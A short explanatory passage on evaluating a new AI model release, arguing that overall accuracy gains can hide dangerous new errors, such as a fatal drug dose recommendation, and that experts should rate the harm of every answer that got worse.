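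A new model can be clearly more accurate overall and still make dangerous new errors. One of the 20 newly wrong answers might recommend a fatal dose of a drug, while the 40 corrections might all concern minor details. Before the developer releases the new model, experts should read every answer that became worse and rate how much harm it could do.
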